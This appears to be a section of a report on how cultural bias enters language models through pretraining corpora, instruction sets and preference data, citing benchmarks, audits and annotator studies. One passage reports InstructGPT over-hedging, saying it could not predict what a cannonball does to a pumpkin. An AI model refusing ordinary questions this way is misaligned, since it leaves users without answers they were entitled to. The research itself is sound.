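The Western dish ranks higher in three of the six pairs, so the score is 50%. For a sentence like this one, the score should be close to 0%.

The score counts how often a Western item is more probable than an Arab one, but not by how much. If the model gave Makloube a probability of 0.9, it would nearly always write Makloube, but the score would only drop to 33%, because mansaf would still be less probable than lasagne and pizza. A high score means that Western items outrank many Arab ones, not that the model usually writes Western ones.

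The 16 models in the study mostly scored between 40% and 60% on the sentences that called for an Arab item, about the same as on the neutral ones. Putting the word "Arab" before the sentence made little difference, but adding a few examples of Arab items lowered the score for most models. Multilingual models tended to have higher (worse) scores than models trained only on Arabic, but the Arabic-only models scored high too, so English text cannot be the whole explanation.

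To see how much Arabic text itself contributes to Western bias, Naous and colleagues trained 4-gram models on six Arabic corpora and scored each model. Arabic Wikipedia was the most Western, followed by international news and then web crawls, while local news and tweets were the least. Many Arabic Wikipedia articles are about Western subjects, so a quality filter that favours pages resembling an encyclopedia could make an Arabic corpus more Western.

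### The same sentences in Arabic and English

CAMeL was only in Arabic, so it could not separate what models know about Arab culture from how well they handle Arabic. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (Naous and Xu, 2025) introduced CAMeL-2, a larger version with every item and context in both Arabic and English. It has 58,086 items and 367 contexts, of which 250 are the Arab-specific sentences from CAMeL and 117 are longer passages from social media.

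Models favoured the West more when prompted in Arabic than in English. With English prompts, bias scores for names and locations fell to between 15% and 30% for several models, but scores for food and drink were high in both languages.

A second test used the longer passages. The researchers inserted an Arab or a Western item into the same passage and asked the model to pick it out, for example by naming the dish that someone was cooking. The model needs no knowledge of the dish's origin for this, only an understanding of the passage. These are the accuracies for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta:

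| Type of item | Arabic text: Arab (%) | Arabic text: Western (%) | English text: Arab (%) | English text: Western (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 80.7 | 95.6 | 98.6 | 99.9 |
| Female names | 63.4 | 77.4 | 99.9 | 99.1 |
| Sports clubs | 68.6 | 79.0 | 92.8 | 96.0 |
| Male names | 75.5 | 76.2 | 99.4 | 99.8 |
| Food | 84.1 | 84.7 | 95.8 | 98.2 |
| Religious places | 82.5 | 83.0 | 98.5 | 97.7 |
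| Authors | 92.6 | 90.3 | 99.0 | 99.2 |
| Beverages | 82.7 | 78.2 | 99.1 | 97.7 |

For locations, the gap is 15 points in Arabic and about 1 in English, so the model can evidently recognise an Arab town when it reads about one in English. Three types account for nearly all of the gap, and the model did better on the Arab items for authors and beverages, so the table doesn't show a uniform preference for the West.

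### Why common words cause trouble

Naous and Xu looked for causes by counting how often each item appears in mC4, a public web corpus. Accuracy was poor for items that appeared fewer than ten times, as expected if accuracy depends on frequency. It improved as items became more common and was best between about 1,000 and 100,000 appearances. Above a million appearances it fell again, much more steeply in Arabic than in English.

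Many of the most frequent items are also ordinary Arabic words. "Makloube" is a dish, but the word also means "flipped". One model found the dish in the English version of a passage but missed it in the Arabic original. When lasagne replaced makloube, the model found it in both languages. "Matrouha" is a place, but its name also means "proposed". The word appears more than a million times, but most of the sentences containing it are presumably about proposals and give the model no information about the place.

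Locations make a good test because only some of their names have a second meaning in Arabic. Beirut's name, for example, comes from Phoenician and has no other meaning in Arabic. Among the most common Arab locations, models with around 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) reached nearly 90% accuracy on names with one meaning, but barely 70% on names with several. Llama's accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% for countries with the most ambiguous place names. It was highest for the Comoros, where place names come from Comorian. Accuracy on Western places was near 90% throughout, because a foreign name written in Arabic letters seldom matches an existing word. Exceptions include "Yvonne", which can be spelled the same way as "iPhone".

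English has fewer of these collisions, partly because it capitalises names. To measure this, Naous and Xu tagged the part of speech of common names in running text and calculated the entropy of the tags, which is 0 if a word always plays the same grammatical role. Arabic names scored 0.80 bits and English names 0.10. Removing the capitals raised the English figure only to 0.27, so capitalisation explains only part of the difference.

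The Arabic script adds to the confusion because Persian, Urdu and several other languages also use it. The name of the Moroccan town of Ouazzane looks like the Persian word for "weight". Accuracy on Arab items fell as those items appeared more often in text from these languages, especially for places and dishes. First names were less affected, probably because Persian and Urdu speakers use many of the same names.

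The last possible cause is the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens for the model, keeping common words whole and splitting rare ones into pieces. Models did worst on Arab locations that fit into a single token, especially when that token was also an ordinary word. Models with very large Arabic vocabularies, which have more single-token words, did worse on such items than models with medium ones. The evidence for this cause is weaker than for word senses, because the words that get their own token are also the frequent, ambiguous ones, and models with different vocabularies differ in many other ways. The tokenizer also splits a word the same way whatever it means, so splitting alone would not tell the model which sense was intended.

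More Arabic text would help with the rare items. It would help less with Matrouha, because new text would add more uses of the word to mean proposals along with a few mentions of the place. AceGPT v2, a version of Llama 3 with further training on Arabic, shows both effects. It did 9 points better on Arab food than on Western food, but still 11 points worse on Arab locations and on Arab female names than on Western ones. Larger models handled ambiguous names better, but models of every size still did worse on them than on unambiguous names. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

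If features of the language cause much of the gap, its size and direction should vary between languages. *Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025) extended the tests to nine Asian languages and found such variation. When four open models picked items out of a passage, they did better on local items more often than on Western ones. In Japanese text, Google's Gemma 3 scored 16 points higher on Japanese items than on Western ones. Llama and Qwen did better on Western items in Vietnamese and Urdu. In English, the gaps were mostly between 1 and 5 points and consistently favoured neither group.

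The bias scores, which measure how often a model gives the Western item a higher probability than the local one, were 30% to 40% for most languages, even in sentences that only a local item could complete. A model that is good at finding a Japanese dish in a text can therefore still be too unlikely to suggest one. Alibaba's Qwen had the lowest scores in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, possibly because it was trained on more text from the region.

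### Wrong company

How often a dish appears matters less than which countries appear with it. Lavrouk, Naous and colleagues (2025), in *What are Foundation Models Cooking in the Post-Soviet World?*, asked models in Russian and Ukrainian where dishes came from, and compared the answers with documents in mC4. For each dish, they counted the documents that mention it with its true country of origin, and calculated their share of all documents that mention it with any country.

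Suppose one dish appears with its true origin in 1,000 of the 10,000 documents that mention it, and another in 50 of 60. The first has twenty times as many correct pairings, but they make up only 10% of its documents, against 83% for the second. Accuracy rose with both the number and the share of correct pairings, and more steeply with the share. A small set of mostly correct documents can therefore improve accuracy more than a large set of mostly misleading ones.

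The researchers read 400 misleading sentences in each language to trace their origins. Many errors in Russian and Ukrainian came from badly scraped web pages, which were not a serious problem in English. The Ukrainian data was also misleading because many Ukrainians use Russian words in Ukrainian sentences. In the Ukrainian corpus, 41% of the dish mentions used the Russian name. Models did worst on dishes whose two names were about equally common. In uncertain cases, they tended to answer "Russia" in Russian and "Ukraine" in Ukrainian.

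### Tracing an answer back to the training text

These studies used mC4 as a substitute for training data that only the companies could see. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, avoided this problem by choosing OLMo-7B, an English model with a public, searchable corpus. For each of 110 cultures, they had the model complete sentences such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat", 300 times for food and 300 times for clothing.

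They then asked whether the corpus gave the model a reason to link each item with the culture. The method has three steps:

1. Find the documents that mention both the item and the culture. A document counts as evidence if the two appear within 2,048 tokens of each other and it names that culture at least as often as all others combined. If it names the culture less often, but at least half as often as the others, the two must be within two sentences of each other.
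2. Divide the number of these documents by the number of all documents that mention the item. The result is the contribution score.
3. Compare the scores of all the cultures for which the model produced the item. If one culture's score is far above the rest (at least 2.6 standard deviations above the mean), the link counts as memorised.

Miso soup passes this test for Japan, and so does the business suit, which is common there but is not a Japanese symbol. Of the distinct foods the model named, 46% were memorised for at least one culture, but these made up only about 4% of its food answers. Memorised items made up under 1% of its clothing answers. Generic items made up 79% of the food answers (chicken and rice, for example) and 91% of the clothing answers (such as jeans and T-shirts). Almost all the generic clothes appeared in the corpus at least 1,000 times as often as the culture-specific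 ones.

Cultures varied widely around the average. About 42% of the food answers for Mexico were memorised items, compared with none for Trinidad. For clothing, 65 of the 110 cultures had no memorised items. Cultures mentioned in more documents tended to have more memorised foods, with a rank correlation of 0.67 (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly).

The model also attributed some cultures' items to other cultures. For example, it described South Koreans wearing kimonos, which is a worse mistake than describing them in jeans, since jeans are at least plausible. Documents that mention South Korea, Japan and kimonos together tend to be about Asian fashion, art and weddings. Cultures with more text about their food or clothing also had those items appear more often in answers about other cultures, with rank correlations of 0.72 for food and 0.76 for clothing.

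This is the most direct evidence that corpus frequency affects a model's output about a culture, but it comes from one fairly small model and two subjects. It is also correlational, since nobody retrained the model without the kimono documents.

### Stereotypes learned from text

The same statistics also link people's names to traits. When Naous and colleagues asked models in Arabic for stories about characters with Arab or Western names, the models described Arab characters as "poor" more often and Western characters as "wealthy" more often. Many of the stories about Arab characters began with a birth into a poor and modest family. More recent models show traces of this bias when they rate texts. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), 15 of 19 models gave higher laziness ratings to texts with Arab names. The average difference was only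 0.005, so the agreement between models is more striking than the size of the effect.

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, connected such stereotypes to word counts. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as a claim that Italy is full of "lazy" or "diligent" people, and checked which version a model found more probable. They then measured how strongly each word was tied to the group in the model's training data, using pointwise mutual information:

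PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ].

If two words each appear in one passage in a thousand, they would appear together by chance in one passage in a million. If they actually appear together in eight passages in a million, their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log₂ 8, or 3.

The models favoured the stereotyped sentence more when the group and the stereotyped word were more strongly associated, compared with the alternative. This correlation remained after controlling for word frequency and sentence length. It was absent before training and consistently present from step 2,000. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the preference for stereotypes grew fastest in the first 7% of pre-training, while the model was learning basic language skills. The model probably acquired both by learning which words go together.

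Changing the mix of training text had uneven results. Leaving out Reddit brought gender scores closer to neutral on two tests but moved race scores in opposite directions. Some of this may be noise, because ten models that differed only in their random starting point varied by 19 percentage points on stereotypes about physical appearance, but by only 4 on the test as a whole.

Stereotypes also depend on the language of the prompt. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) examined about 650,000 short stories written by 23 recent models in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one trait of the main character, and the researchers recorded other traits that were at least twice as common in those stories as in general. A panel of 247 people rated how harmful these links were. Every model produced between 20 and 45 harmful links, a quarter of which appeared in at least half of the models.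 Twelve models, for instance, linked Jewish characters to jobs in finance.

About half of the harmful links a model produced appeared in no more than two languages. English stories tended to portray Latin American immigrants as poorly educated, while the link between rural life and illiteracy appeared almost only in languages spoken in developing countries. Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, found similar differences between languages inside three smaller models. When they switched off internal features related to stereotypes one at a time, only 6% to 18% of the features tested had consistent effects across languages.

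Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that models share so many stereotypes because they share training data and methods, but they could not check this against the text that commercial models learned from. They found no clear relationship between the number of harmful associations in a language and the amount of training text in that language. An all-British panel decided which associations in the Hindi and Arabic stories counted as harmful.

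## Instruction data: how much cultural content fine-tuning sets hold

Instruction sets are much smaller than web corpora, usually a few thousand to a few million examples. A base model's training data may describe thousands of Bangladeshi weddings, but the model learns from instruction examples whether an answer about weddings should mention them. Developers therefore have a lot of influence when they choose who writes the examples.

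### Where prompts and answers come from

Some developers ask people to write examples. The software company Databricks had its employees write about 15,000 prompts and answers for a dataset called Dolly, which reflects what the staff of one American company thought to ask. Other developers collect logs of real chatbot conversations, as in the WildChat dataset. These logs show what people want to know, but they include only people who already use chatbots.

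A cheaper method is to convert older research datasets with templates. For example, a template can turn a film review labelled "positive" into the question "Is this review positive or negative?" with the answer "positive". Most of the older datasets were in English. xP3, a converted collection, covers 46 languages, but all its instructions are in English.

The cheapest method is to have another model write the examples. GPT-3.5 wrote the 52,000 examples in Alpaca, an early English set. Bactrian-X covers 52 languages, but its prompts are the English prompts of Alpaca and Dolly run through Google Translate. A model trained on its Swahili data therefore learns to answer questions that GPT-3.5 or Databricks employees wrote in English.

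Large sets now mix all of these. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the Allen Institute for AI's models, says that 14% of the prompts in Dolci Instruct come from WildChat, 5% from the volunteer-written Aya dataset and 4% from FLAN, a converted collection. Mathematics, code, tool use and reasoning puzzles make up 60%. The developers also replaced answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1, so the set may pair a question from a user in Dhaka with an answer from an American company's model.

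Developers choose fine-tuning datasets in a way that makes them unlikely to select cultural data. The Olmo team added one dataset at a time to a basic mix and compared average scores on eight tests. Adding Aya raised the average from 29.0 to 29.1, while adding WildChat raised it to 30.9. The tests covered subjects such as mathematics, code and following instructions, and none was designed to measure cultural knowledge.

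### How volunteers wrote Aya

Aya is the main attempt to have speakers write instruction data in their own languages. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,997 people from 119 countries signed up on a website built by the research community of the AI company Cohere. They wrote new prompts and answers, edited existing ones and rated each other's work. The dataset has 204,114 examples in 65 languages, about 139,000 of them written from scratch. The organisers encouraged volunteers to draw on their own culture, history and region, and many did. One Igbo example describes the new yam festival, and a Malay one describes nasi lemak, a rice dish.

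About 59% of the contributions came from Asia and 27% from Africa, a very different balance from the web's. Within a language, a few people often made most of the contributions. The median language had 15 contributors. In 12 languages the five most active people wrote everything, and in Zulu and Sindhi a single volunteer did. More than two thirds of those who signed up were between 18 and 35, and 68% were men. Singh and colleagues warn that the French examples might cover the food and history of France but include little about Québec, Togo or Senegal.

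Circumstances also affected who could take part. A group of 35 Burmese volunteers started strongly but withdrew when civil war broke out. Malagasy ended up with 14,597 examples and Kurdish with 79.

### The Culture Funnel audit

In June 2026 Sahu and colleagues at Cohere's research lab published the largest count so far of cultural content in training data. They used Cohere's Command A model to tag 5.6 million items for culture, subject, task and place.

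| Dataset | Use | Items tagged | Cultural content (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pre-training | 860,000 | 65.0 |
| Dolci Instruct | Instruction tuning | 1,510,000 | 12.1 |
| UltraFeedback | Preference training | 61,900 | 17.9 |
| OpenThoughts | Reasoning training | 110,000 | 0.8 |
| Aya | Instruction tuning | 134,000 | 68.0 |
| PRISM | Preference training | 8,010 | 50.3 |
| ShareLM | Users' conversations with AI | 2,910,000 | 23.9 |

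The first four rows show the "culture funnel", in which web text has many cultural references and the popular datasets for later stages have few. The cultural content that remains is mostly facts or passing references, such as names and foods, with much less about how people behave in particular situations.

Sahu and colleagues attribute the drop largely to subject matter. Mathematics accounts for 42% of the tagged Dolci prompts and 89% of OpenThoughts, but less than 0.1% of the CulturaX sample. Yet the share also falls within each subject:

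| Subject | CulturaX (%) | Dolci (%) | UltraFeedback (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities and arts | 88.3 | 49.0 | 35.7 |
| Social sciences | 87.3 | 39.5 | 32.2 |
| General | 74.2 | 27.5 | 29.6 |
| Law | 58.4 | 20.9 | 14.6 |
| Medicine | 30.2 | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| Mathematics | 18.3 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| Code | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Differences in subject mix explain an estimated quarter to just over half of the drop in cultural share from CulturaX (65%) to Dolci (12%), so cutting back on mathematics and code would not close the gap. If Dolci had the same mix of subjects as CulturaX, its cultural share would be about 26%. If CulturaX had Dolci's mix, its share would be about 35%.

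Adding languages widens the range of places a set covers but soon stops raising its cultural share. The same automatic language detector finds 114 languages in Dolci and 109 in Aya, yet Dolci's cultural share is less than a fifth of Aya's. (The detector overcounts, since Aya has only 65.) Aya differs in that its organisers asked for cultural material. Aya prompts make up 5% of Dolci, and if they are as cultural as Aya in general, they supply about a third of Dolci's cultural prompts.

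The places mentioned are unevenly spread too. India comes first in both CulturaX and Dolci, while only one African and one South American country are in the top 50 in CulturaX. India's rank is probably due in part to the sampling, which took 10,000 documents from every language except English and so favoured countries with many written languages. Shares within a single language avoid this problem. In Spanish, 32% of the cultural documents with a known location are about Spain and 13% about Mexico, which has far more people.

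### A large drop, but not a steady one

The paper describes a consistent decline across successive stages, as does a summary Sahu and colleagues wrote for Cohere's website in August, but their totals rise from 12.1% in the instruction set, Dolci, to 17.9% in the preference set, UltraFeedback. UltraFeedback has a lower share than Dolci in seven of the eleven subjects, but its total is higher because only 4% of its prompts are mathematics. Without mathematics, the two sets are almost level, at 18.7% and 18.4%. The audit therefore supports a large drop after pre-training and a near absence of cultural content in reasoning data, but no clear trend between the instruction and preference stages.

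The datasets also come from separate projects, and the audit does not follow one model through its training. In Olmo 3's pipeline, most preference-stage prompts come from Dolci Instruct itself. PRISM collects conversations from people in many countries, and half of its content is cultural, so preference data can hold that much cultural content if its makers want it to.

Several choices in the audit affect the numbers:

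- *Missing data.* Sahu and colleagues left code and tool-use data out of their Dolci sample. If none of the roughly 646,000 untagged items are cultural, the true share is about 8%. This would make the drop from pre-training steeper and the later rise larger.
- *Sampling.* English makes up only 12% of the CulturaX sample, far below its share of the web. The 65% is an average across languages, not the proportion a model would meet in training.
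- *Prompts only.* For CulturaX the tagger read whole documents of up to 5,000 tokens, but for the later stages it read only the prompts. A long document has more room for a cultural reference than a one-line question.
- *A broad definition.* The tagger's instructions count a sum about wedding costs in rupees as cultural, and also a request to translate a book from Russian to Korean. As a result, 95% of translation tasks carry a cultural tag.

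Tagging only prompts also misses cultural answers to prompts with no cultural content. Sahu and colleagues reasonably assume that a cultural prompt will get a cultural answer, but "How should I plan my wedding?" would probably count as non-cultural even if the example answer were full of bridesmaids and rehearsal dinners. Such answers teach a model which culture to treat as the default.

The tags are uncertain, partly because human annotators disagreed about culture. The tagger also matched the majority of annotators imperfectly, with an alpha ranging from 0.11 in Traditional Chinese to 0.61 in Hindi in a check that used only prompts from Aya. Errors of this size are unlikely to produce the gap between 65% and 12%, but they could easily affect the gap between 12% and 18%.

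ShareLM may be a better comparison than web pages because it shows what people ask an assistant. An assistant's conversations don't need to resemble a random sample of the web. About 24% of ShareLM's items have cultural content, twice the share in Dolci.

### Whether a falling share causes forgetting

If the 65% figure held for all of CulturaX, the corpus would have about 4.7 billion documents with cultural content. Dolci has about 182,000 cultural prompts, or roughly one for every 25,000 of those documents. A low share does no harm by itself, but training on mathematics and code might overwrite cultural knowledge, or the model might keep the knowledge but get too little training in using it. Sahu and colleagues raise the risk of forgetting but say they do not know how much of it happens.

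Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, measured it by putting the same multiple-choice questions to models before and after a stage of training. They counted the share of questions, F, that a model got right before and wrong after, then subtracted the number expected from lucky guesses:

F_true = F − [(1 − a_pre) / (k − 1)] × (1 − a_post),

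where a_pre and a_post are the model's accuracy before and after, and k is the number of options. If accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, guessing accounts for (0.2 / 3) × 0.3, or 2% of the questions.

Across almost 30 combinations of model and training method, forgetting was mostly low to moderate. Instruction tuning caused spikes in forgetting on questions about culture and general knowledge, while performance in mathematics improved. When developers trained base models directly on reasoning, forgetting was generally low, but it was large on questions about culture. Larger models forgot less after instruction tuning.

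This study is the best support for the funnel argument because it finds losses in the area the audit would predict. However, Harmon and colleagues note that a wrong answer may mean the model failed to retrieve information it still retains. Models that give the right local answer when a prompt names the country have clearly not lost that information. The study also did not vary the cultural share of the training data, so it cannot show that a higher share would have prevented the losses.

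A higher share of cultural prompts may not be enough to improve a model's cultural performance. When Sahu and colleagues trained an already fine-tuned model further on Dolci's cultural prompts alone, its scores on cultural tests hardly changed, though adding culture tags to the full data helped more. Masoud, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied other dataset properties in *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness of Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned three models on 9 to 13 datasets each in Arabic, Japanese and Chinese, including news, exam questions and social media posts, and measured features such as vocabulary, repetition and similarity of meaning. No combination of these features predicted cultural performance for every model and language.

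### When a few models write the answers

Synthetic data, or text written by a model, could narrow the cultural range even if the prompts are varied. Suppose 70% of the wedding texts in a model's training data describe a white dress. The model may then put a white dress in 90% of the example answers it writes, and a second model trained on those answers starts from 90%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the risk that generated data loses uncommon perspectives and the student model ends up with an exaggerated version of its teacher's biases. The loss grows if developers repeat the process. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) cites several experiments in which models trained repeatedly on synthetic data converged on similar outputs.

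Gaps in the teacher model also affect the synthetic data it produces. In tests on six languages, *Polyglot Teachers* (2026) found that models produced better training data in languages with a larger share of Common Crawl, so languages with little web text tend to get worse synthetic data too. Giving the teacher a local topic may not be enough. *C-Mining* (2026) warns, based on earlier work rather than a new test, that models often drift back to Western perspectives as they expand on such topics.

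The evidence for using several teacher models as a remedy is mixed. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) reports that Llama models fine-tuned on data from several models kept a more varied vocabulary, and were better at predicting human writing, than those fine-tuned on data from one. However, the study measured wording, and more varied wording can still describe the same cultural content, such as a church wedding. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that leading models often give very similar answers to open-ended questions, so a second or third teacher may add little.

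The strongest evidence against a general collapse comes from Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*. They asked 27 models, released between late 2022 and 2025, about 155 topics, many of them specific to one of 12 countries. They split the answers into 70 million factual claims, grouped claims with the same meaning, and calculated

D = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i),

where p_i is the share of claims in group i. D is the effective number of different claims. Ten equally common claims give a D of 10, but if one of the ten makes up 91% and the rest 1% each, D is only about 1.6.

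Diversity rose over those three years in every model family except Alibaba's Qwen, even though synthetic data was becoming common. The models still offered less variety than an ordinary web search, and larger models offered less than smaller ones. On topics about a particular country, their answers matched English Wikipedia better than Wikipedia in the local language. So models can produce a wider range of claims and still draw mainly on English sources.

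Synthetic data can also add cultural range if developers base it on local material. *UPDESH* (2025) presented 9.5 million synthetic examples in 13 Indian languages, with content grounded in each language's culture. Models fine-tuned on them improved considerably on cultural tests, so the source material seems to matter more than whether a person or a machine wrote the text. The project also found that AI models were limited judges of culturally nuanced answers, which is a problem for developers who rely on them to check such data.

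## Preference data: who judges the answers, and which answers they are shown

Preference data can acquire a cultural slant from the people who judge the answers, the instructions they follow, or the answers they choose between. Fixing one of these may leave the others unchanged. For example, hiring annotators in Dhaka does little to reduce the slant if every wedding plan they are shown is set in a church.

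### The annotators of 2022

Most public information about annotators comes from a few papers that developers published in 2022. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, compared the surveys in them:

| Dataset | People surveyed | Country | White (%) | Aged 55 or over (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (OpenAI) | 19 | Philippines 22%, Bangladesh 22%, US 17%, others 39% | 32 | 5 |
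| Helpful and harmless assistant (Anthropic) | 28 | US | 68 | 0 |
| Red teaming (Anthropic) | 115 | US | 82 | 16 |
| Sparrow (DeepMind) | 533 | UK | 81 | 12 |

To help train InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, Ouyang and colleagues (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022) hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Only 19 of them answered a survey about their backgrounds, and the percentages work out to four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of seven other countries.

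Anthropic collected its preference data from workers in the United States. It also tried an international pool but found the quality lower in informal spot checks, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). About 20 people produced some 80% of the data. A small group also did most of the red teaming, in which workers try to provoke harmful answers. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports that about 50 of the 324 workers carried out roughly 80% of the attacks. Two thirds of the workers had a college degree, twice the national share.

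### Screening and instructions

OpenAI chose annotators for InstructGPT partly by how well they agreed with its own staff. Ouyang and colleagues had candidates flag sensitive text and rank answers, did the same tasks themselves, and looked for about 75% agreement. A candidate in Manila whose idea of rudeness differed from the researchers' was therefore less likely to be hired. So although more Bangladeshis than Americans answered the survey of InstructGPT annotators, the model did not necessarily acquire a Bangladeshi outlook.

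The annotators OpenAI hired worked from written guidelines and could use a shared chat room to ask the researchers about hard cases. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as well as the annotators'. The prompts narrowed the data further, since they came mainly from OpenAI's early customers and at least 96% were in English.

The published guidelines, which cover the final evaluation of the model, do take some account of other countries. They specify that "football" should not mean American football and that "the president" is not necessarily the American one. In borderline cases, annotators are to ask which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant, a standard that varies between cultures.

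Guidelines can affect a model in ways its developers did not intend. OpenAI told annotators to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and InstructGPT then hedged too much. When a user asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the guidelines were the cause but did not test this. Guidelines on politeness, directness or neutrality about religion could spread a cultural norm in the same way.

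Anthropic largely let annotators decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The annotators agreed with Anthropic's researchers on only about 63% of comparisons, when random guessing would give 50%. Looser guidelines leave more room for annotators' own values, but these annotators all lived in one country.

Nobody outside the leading companies could draw up the same table for today's models. Lambert (2026) reports in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers now buy most preference data from specialist vendors. A small contract costs around $500,000, runs for about six weeks and comes with long, detailed instructions. No developer has yet released an open model with both its full human preference data and an account of how the data was collected. Lambert's open questions include who the annotators are and whether they follow the instructions or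 their own values.

Working conditions may also affect annotators' judgments. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that prolonged stress changes which answers annotators reward. If everyone in a workplace shifts in the same direction, averaging their labels will not remove the effect. So far this is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it.

### PRISM

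PRISM is the best-known attempt to widen the pool of annotators. Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples matched to the British and American censuses. Participants described themselves and their values in a survey, then held up to six conversations with AI models: two on any subject, two on something important to them and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four models, drawn from a pool of 21, answered each opening prompt. Participants rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100. They had no guidelines about what makes an answer good, so the ratings reflect their own standards.

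The models' rankings depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. But these shifts are weak evidence that preferences differ by region, because only 60 participants were born in Asia and 118 in Africa (91 of them in South Africa), and rankings from random groups of 100 participants also varied a good deal.

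The differences between individuals are better established. People who asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists, still rated the answers differently. In the American sample, participants would choose the most popular model over three randomly selected others only 45% of the time, compared with 25% if they chose blindly.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated panels of 100 Americans, each picking one model for everybody. All-white panels seemed to produce a slightly higher average rating across the whole population than representative panels did, but they left non-white people worse off.

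PRISM's sample is far from representative of the world's population. Almost half of the participants lived in the United States or Britain, 65% were white, and 99% of the text is in English. Only 31 participants were Muslim and five were Hindu, although the two religions together have about three billion followers.

### Answers that nobody offered

Even a representative panel can judge only the answers it sees. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the paper that introduced Meta's Community Alignment dataset. They prepared 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or writing help. They paired each prompt with the default answer of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and three hand-picked answers, two from opposite ends of a scale of values and one balanced. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally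 representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of the prompts in a local language and chose a favourite answer to each.

For 70% of the prompts, the answers differed along one of the two axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map, which summarises responses to the World Values Survey. One axis runs from traditional values, which emphasise religion, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which put individual autonomy first. A traditional or survival choice scored 0, a balanced one 0.5, and a secular-rational or self-expression one 1. A person's position on each axis was the average score of their choices, excluding prompts where they picked the Llama answer.

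Zhang and colleagues then had 21 leading models answer the same prompts freely. GPT-4o compared each reply with the balanced answer. It agreed with the hand-made labels 80% to 91% of the time on this task. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the secular-rational and self-expression corner of the map.

The paper's headline figure is that these replies match only 41% of human preference scores. To calculate it, Zhang and colleagues took the models' lowest score on each axis and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. If the lowest scores were 0.6 and 0.55, for example, a person at 0.7 and 0.6 would count, but a person at 0.7 and 0.4 would not. The other 59% of people leaned further towards tradition or security, on at least one axis, than any of the models did. The 41% figure does not measure how often models give people the answer they want.

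The skew was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented replies. An English-only test would therefore overstate the problem for some users. But most preference datasets are in English, so annotators usually compare English answers.

To collect preferences, developers usually run a model several times with some randomness in its word choice, then show annotators up to four of the answers. Zhang and colleagues found that these sets rarely offered much choice of values. On average, only 15% of the sets included an answer expressing traditional values, and 30% included one expressing survival values. Changing the amount of randomness did not reliably widen the choice, because differently worded answers can still express the same values.

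When a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss," some people would want the reply to draw on their faith, while others would prefer secular comfort, such as a reminder that healing takes time. If all four answers shown to a religious annotator are secular, the annotator can only pick the kindest or best written one, and the dataset records a preference for secular comfort.

The same point can be put in symbols. Suppose an annotator's liking for an answer is

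liking = q + w·f,

where f is 1 if the answer mentions faith and 0 if it does not, w is how much the annotator values that, and q covers everything else. A reward model learns from differences between answers, and the difference between answers 1 and 2 is

(q₁ − q₂) + w(f₁ − f₂).

If neither answer mentions faith, f₁ − f₂ is 0 and w disappears. Every value of w then fits the data equally well, however many annotators the developer hires. The reward model will still give religious answers a score, but that score won't reflect the annotators' views on faith.

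### Generating answers that differ

Zhang and colleagues propose having one model write all four answers together, with the instruction to "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. With this method, 60% of sets included a traditional answer and 53% included a survival one, although the instruction mentioned neither. The models evidently could write such answers but seldom did so by default.

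To test whether this affects training, the researchers paired PRISM's prompts with three sets of answers: ordinary samples from Llama, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and varied answers from Llama alone. GPT-4o simulated an annotator who always favoured one of the four values. They then tried to adapt two Llama models to each value using four common methods. After fine-tuning on either of the first two sets, the adapted models expressed the target value better than the originals only about half the time, no better than chance. With the varied answers, they did so about 70% to 90% of the time.

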